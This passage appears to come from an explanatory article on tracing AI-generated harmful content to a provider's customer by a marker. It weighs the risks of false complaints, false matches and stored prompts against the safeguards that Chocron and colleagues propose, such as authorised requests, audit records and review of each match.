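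Tracing by marker avoids a general register, because a provider looks up a customer only after someone reports harm. But a malicious person could invent a complaint to expose an anonymous critic, and a false match could lead a provider to suspend an innocent customer. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, keep an auditable record of each request, and require a review of each match, by the provider's staff or through a legal process, before anyone acts on it. Providers would also have to store customers' prompts temporarily, and those may contain the medical and financial details that Flanagan wants to protect. A shorter storage period would reduce the privacy risk but leave a target less time to report the harm and have a search started.
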